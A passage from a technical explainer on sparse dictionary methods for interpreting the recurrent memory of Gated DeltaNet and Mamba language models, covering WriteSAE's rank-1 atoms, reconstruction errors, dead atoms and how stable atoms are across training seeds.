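In this circuit, the recurrent state carries the question and attention retrieves the answer. Tracing a feature for "wood" would therefore require following the recurrence back to the question and attention back to the list. Zeng and colleagues worked with whole groups of layers, but Qwen-Scope includes dictionaries for the residual stream just before layer 19. Researchers could find the features that differ between two questions at the final token and transplant only those. If the answer still switched, those features would be the ones that determine what attention retrieves.

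## How is a dictionary trained on the recurrent state?

The main published method is WriteSAE, which Young released in May 2026. Young trains each dictionary on the state of a single head and gives every atom the same matrix shape as the model's own writes. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, atoms of this shape reconstruct the states of some layers almost as well as unrestricted atoms do. But most atoms in the main dictionary are dead, and individual atoms almost never reappear when Young repeats the training with a new random seed.

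### Turning the state back into text

The earlier paper *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* used an autoencoder to find out what Mamba remembers. Hossain, Logan and colleagues ran a frozen Mamba over a passage and saved the final state of every layer, along with the convolution's stored inputs. They loaded these into a second Mamba, the decoder, as its starting memory and trained it to reproduce the passage. They trained a separate decoder for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens.

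The score was ROUGE F1, scaled to 100, which measures the overlap between the original and reconstructed text. For Mamba-130m, it fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better on long passages.

Numbers were the hardest to recover. In news text, the reconstructions from Mamba-130m omitted 50.8 percent of numbers and 35.8 percent of organisation names. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these rates were 22.7 and 12.3 percent. At 256 tokens, the smaller model scored 41.6 on mathematics problems and 69.7 on web pages. It scored 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 on versions of the same tweets in Standard American English.

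Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets numbers partly because each one is rare in its training data. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner (a word like "the") about 16,000 times. They attribute the forgetting to pretraining rather than to a fixed limit of the architecture. Mamba-130m's memory size is consistent with this, since its 24 layers hold 589,824 state values, or 2,304 for each token of a 256-token passage.

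The researchers acknowledge that the decoder may cause some omissions. Because it is a language model, it can guess a predictable word that it failed to read from the state, but not an arbitrary number. This would exaggerate the difference between numbers and ordinary words. On random sequences of number tokens, the score at 256 tokens was only 0.5, and some of that drop may be because the decoder was trained on ordinary text.

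This method can show that a number is recoverable from Mamba's memory, but not which layer stores it or in what form. The decoder takes in the whole memory at once and produces text, with no intermediate features that a researcher could inspect or edit. A sparse dictionary would split the memory into parts that recur across many texts.

### Atoms shaped like writes

A Gated DeltaNet write is the outer product of a key and a value, which makes it a rank-1 matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Young gives each atom this shape too, as the product of a key direction p_i and a value direction u_i. The reconstruction of the state is

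Ŝ_t = Σ z_i p_i u_iᵀ + B

where z_i is the activation of atom i and B is a constant matrix. To compute the activations, the main version of WriteSAE uses a bilinear encoder, which has its own pair of vectors e_i and f_i for each atom:

z_i = e_iᵀ S_t f_i

The encoder looks up the key direction e_i in the state and measures how far the result points along f_i. It then keeps only the largest activations, as in an ordinary TopK dictionary.

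Suppose a 2 by 2 state stores the value (3, 4) under the key (1, 0), so its rows are (3, 4) and (0, 0). An atom that uses the key direction (1, 0) and the value direction (0.6, 0.8) in both the encoder and decoder has an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Multiplying the atom by 5 reproduces the state. An atom with the key direction (0, 1) has an activation of zero.

In the real dictionaries, an atom's encoder and decoder vectors can differ. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.65 for the atoms that align best with writes at the main head, layer 9 head 4. The activation is therefore only a rough measure of how much of the atom the state contains. Forcing the encoder vectors to match the decoder vectors would fix this, but it raised the reconstruction error by 49 to 94 percent, depending on the layer.

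Despite the name, the dictionary is trained to reconstruct the accumulated state matrix S_t, not the write that the current token adds to it. The loss does not reward atoms for matching individual writes, so Young had to test whether they did.

### The cost of a flat dictionary

An alternative is to flatten a head's 128 by 128 state into a vector of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on it. Young calls this a flat SAE. A flat atom can be any 128 by 128 pattern, so it can combine up to 128 rank-1 pieces. It also needs 16,384 decoder weights, whereas a rank-1 atom needs 128 + 128 = 256, or 64 times fewer.

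Young gives formulas for the total number of parameters, including biases. With n = 2,048 atoms and d = 16,384 state entries, they give the following totals.

| Design | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Flat encoder and flat atoms | 2nd + n + d | 67,127,296 |
| Flat encoder, rank-1 atoms | nd + 256n + n + d | 34,097,152 |
| Bilinear encoder, rank-1 atoms | 512n + n + d | 1,067,008 |

Changing only the atoms saves about half the parameters, because a flat encoder still needs 16,384 numbers per atom. Changing the encoder as well makes the dictionary 63 times smaller than the flat one.

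WriteSAE's dictionary of 2,048 atoms is small for a recurrent state with 16,384 entries. It has one atom for every eight entries, while Wang and colleagues' residual stream dictionaries have 32 features per entry. A dictionary with fewer atoms than entries can still work if the states use only a small part of the available space. Young's measurements suggest that they do, since the variation in one set of training states had an effective rank of only about 70.

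### Training and reconstruction

Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, 18 of them Gated DeltaNet layers with 16 heads each, according to Qwen's model card. Young ran the model on 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText and recorded the state of each head after every token. This gives about 5 million states per head, although an appendix on training budgets lists only 500,000 for a corpus of 5,000 passages. Young kept a fifth of the data for validation and trained on the rest for 20 epochs.

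The table shows the average squared error on the validation states, in units of 0.00001. Each figure is an average over 16 heads and three seeds, with 32 atoms active per state. The last row shows the ratio of the state's largest singular value to its second largest.

| Encoder and atoms | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat encoder, flat atoms | 2.61 | 2.58 | 30.1 |
| Flat encoder, rank-1 atoms | 2.83 | 2.69 | 52.8 |
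| Bilinear encoder, flat atoms | 3.93 | 3.35 | 39.0 |
| Bilinear encoder, rank-1 atoms | 4.07 | 3.09 | 54.0 |
| Singular value ratio | 12 | 6.8 | 3.0 |

The errors aren't scaled by the size of the states, so they can only be compared within a layer. With a flat encoder, switching to rank-1 atoms raises the error by 8 percent at layer 1 and 4 percent at layer 9, but by 75 percent at layer 17. Young emphasises how small the increase is in the earlier layers.

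However, that comparison leaves out the error added by the bilinear encoder. The full design, which restricts both the encoder and the shape of the atoms, has 56 percent more error than the flat SAE at layer 1 and 20 percent more at layer 9. Nearly all of the extra error at layer 1 comes from the encoder, but at layer 17 the shape of the atoms adds more error than the encoder does.

### Why layer 17 is harder

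Singular values explain the difference between layers. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices at right angles to each other, and the singular values are their sizes. If a state has only two nonzero singular values, 12 and 1, the best rank-1 approximation leaves 1/145 of the state's squared size unexplained, or about 0.7 percent. If the values are 3 and 1, it leaves 10 percent.

Real states can have up to 128 pieces, and the ratio of the top two doesn't determine how large the rest are. If all the others were as large as the second, the top piece would hold 53 percent of the squared size at a ratio of 12 and 7 percent at a ratio of 3. If the smaller pieces fall off similarly in both layers, layer 1's states are closer to a single rank-1 matrix than layer 17's are.

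Flat atoms have an advantage over rank-1 atoms when a state is spread across many pieces. A dictionary with 32 active rank-1 atoms can only build a matrix of rank at most 32, apart from the constant B. If a state had 128 pieces of equal size, even the best 32 atoms would leave 75 percent of it unexplained. One flat atom could reproduce the whole state, if that pattern were common enough for the dictionary to learn.

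Allowing rank-2 atoms barely helps. At layer 9 they lowered average error by 3.1 percent, but when Young inserted the reconstructions into the model, its perplexity was almost the same (20.36, compared with 20.35 for rank-1 atoms).

A state can also be concentrated without any single write being especially important. Young trained a dictionary on a head of DeltaNet, the predecessor without decay, where the top piece held 97.8 percent of the state's squared size. Young explains that piece as an accumulation of all the earlier writes. So a rank-1 atom can reconstruct a state well by capturing what many writes have in common.

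This concentration is different from the rank that Sun and colleagues measured in Qwen3-Next. They counted every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest, so a state could have full rank by their measure even if one piece made up nearly all of it.

### Most atoms are dead at the main head

Young reports that in a sweep of 720 training runs, 32 percent of atoms were dead with the bilinear encoder and 80 percent with the flat SAE. Most of the detailed analysis, however, uses one dictionary for layer 9, head 4, where 85 percent of atoms are dead and only 316 of the 2,048 are alive.

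The sweep covers other runs, which may explain part of the gap. The definition of a dead atom may also differ, since the training code treats an atom as inactive after just 100 steps without an activation. But another of Young's tests suggests that 85 percent is not unusual.

| Training | Bilinear encoder, dead | Flat SAE, dead |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 states, 20 passes | 93.3% | 86.6% |
| 5 million states, 200 passes | 85.8% | 93.4% |

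The bilinear encoder kept more atoms alive only in the longer training, so the claim that it prevents dead atoms depends on the training budget. The 32 percent figure also doesn't apply to the dictionary that Young examines most closely. The dead-atom rates are high for runs that used two countermeasures, an extra loss term for dead atoms and a routine that restarts them every 250 steps.

Each state has 32 active atoms on average and only 316 atoms are alive, so the average live atom is active on about 10 percent of tokens, much more often than a typical residual stream feature. One reason may be that the state changes slowly, so an atom that describes something in memory can stay active long after the model stored it.

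Young also trained a dictionary on the same head with JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each atom instead of fixing the number of active atoms. Only 16 atoms were dead, and the error was about a quarter as large. But an average of 1,142 atoms were active per state, more than half of the dictionary, compared with 32 under BatchTopK. The description is therefore hardly sparse, and the lower error doesn't show that JumpReLU is the better method, because it used 36 times as many active atoms.

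### Registers and bundles

Young compared each atom with the model's write at the tokens where the atom was active, to see whether atoms resemble writes. Atoms with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.05 are called "registers", and the rest are called "bundles". The main dictionary has 222 registers and 94 bundles.

For two rank-1 matrices, this similarity is the product of two ordinary ones:

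cos(p uᵀ, k vᵀ) = cos(p, k) × cos(u, v)

If an atom's key and value directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with those of the write, the overall similarity is 0.25. Two random atoms of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.008 in magnitude, so 0.05 is well above chance. But the median similarity for registers was only 0.262. Even with the best scaling, an atom with that similarity accounts for about 7 percent of the write's squared size. Most registers are therefore roughly aligned with a write but are not copies of it.

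Young gives several examples from this head:

- Atom 53 is a register associated with proper nouns.
- Atom 1335 is a register for delimiters, the symbols that separate parts of a text. It is active on 5.24 percent of the validation tokens.
- Atom 87 is a typical bundle, with a similarity of 0.012.

Atom 758 had the highest similarity, at 0.985. Young stopped using it as the main illustration because it was active on only about 1 in 2,000 tokens and the few examples came from a scan that amplified it.

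The boundary between the classes is fairly clear at this head. Raising the cutoff from 0.02 to 0.10 lowers the number of registers only from 243 to 221. Still, the distribution did not reach the threshold on a standard measure of whether it has two peaks, and Young describes the difference in behaviour as a gradient. Registers were active more often than bundles, with medians of 100 and 70.5 out of 10,000 tokens. The two classes did about equally well when Young put atoms in the place of the model's own writes.

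Young also used principal component analysis to check whether the registers simply follow the main direction of variation among the writes. For atoms 53, 63 and 1335, the similarities between that direction and the write were −0.216, −0.045 and −0.075. Young takes this as evidence that the dictionary learned something a simpler method would miss. The evidence for atom 53 is weaker than it looks, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing it gives a similarity of 0.216, not far below the median register.

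The test doesn't establish that a "bundle" atom is a mixture of several writes, as the name suggests. It compares an atom only with the write at the current token, whereas the encoder reads the whole state. An atom could exactly match a write from 20 tokens earlier that is still in memory, yet count as a bundle because the current write may be unrelated. Comparing each atom with all the earlier writes in the passage would separate these cases from real mixtures. This would need a baseline from other passages, since the highest of many similarity scores will be fairly high by chance.

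### Do the same atoms come back?

When Young retrained the dictionary with other seeds, less than 1 percent of the atoms had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The numbers of registers and bundles were much more stable, varying by 4 to 12 percent across three seeds. Young concludes that classes, rather than individual atoms, carry over between runs.

Some instability is normal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than 50 percent of SAE features stay the same across seeds, and recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss. The Pythia dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* shared 42 percent of their features. But several differences make WriteSAE's figure look worse by comparison.

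The cutoff is stricter, at 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the product rule makes it even harder to meet. If an atom's key and value directions both recur with a cosine of 0.9, the similarity of the whole atom is 0.81 and the atom fails. If the two cosines are equal, each must be about 0.95 for the atom to pass.

Dead atoms may also lower the figure. If the 1 percent refers to all 2,048 atoms, there could be up to 20 matches, or 6 percent of the 316 live atoms. Young's seed determines both the initial weights and the choice of training data, whereas the Pythia dictionaries were trained on the same data in the same order.

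The amount of data could matter most. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a layer of the transformer Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and matched their features with those of a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 percent of features matched closely after 5 million tokens, compared with 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction with the smaller amounts of data was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary. Young's 5 million states per head are at the low end of this range, and many of them are nearly identical to their neighbours. More data might therefore make the atoms considerably more stable, even if it hardly changed the reconstruction error.

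Some instability may also remain even with more data, because different sets of rank-1 matrices can add up to the same state, as in the earlier identity matrix example. If several atoms tend to be active together, two training runs can divide the same part of the state among those atoms in different ways.

Residual stream dictionaries appear to have a similar problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, with a cutoff of 0.7. Features that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstruction. But as a group they covered much the same directions in every run, so the dictionaries had divided the same region differently.

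The same may be true of WriteSAE, and checking would require comparing the space that all the living atoms cover in each of the three runs. One reason for doubt is that in GPT-2, the features that reappeared carried most of the reconstruction. If fewer than 1 percent of WriteSAE's atoms reappear even at a looser cutoff, the unstable atoms must carry nearly all of WriteSAE's reconstruction.

A unique best dictionary can exist in principle. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, any other equally efficient dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features as the true one to describe an input. One condition is that the features occur in varied enough combinations. Recurrent states may not meet this condition, because items the model stored recently stay in the state together for many tokens.

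Atom 53 is one dictionary's description of part of the state, and a dictionary from another run would probably not contain the same atom. For now, then, it would be wrong to call it the model's own proper-noun register. It can still be useful for predicting or changing what the model does, since an intervention can work even if its direction isn't the only possible one.

The proportions of registers and bundles are also weak evidence about the model, because they are stable across seeds but not across training settings. Separate runs on the same head produced 67 registers and 100 bundles with 16 active atoms, 76 and 97 with 32, and 155 and 137 with 64. The main dictionary, which also has 32 active atoms, has 222 registers and 94 bundles. Across these dictionaries, registers make up 40 to 70 percent of the living atoms.

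Some registers might also appear in any recurrent model, since the state is a sum of rank-1 writes and the atoms have the same shape. Training the dictionary on a Gated DeltaNet with random weights would show how many to expect without learned content. A better test of content would check whether every run produces an atom that is active on proper nouns, even if its direction differs between runs.
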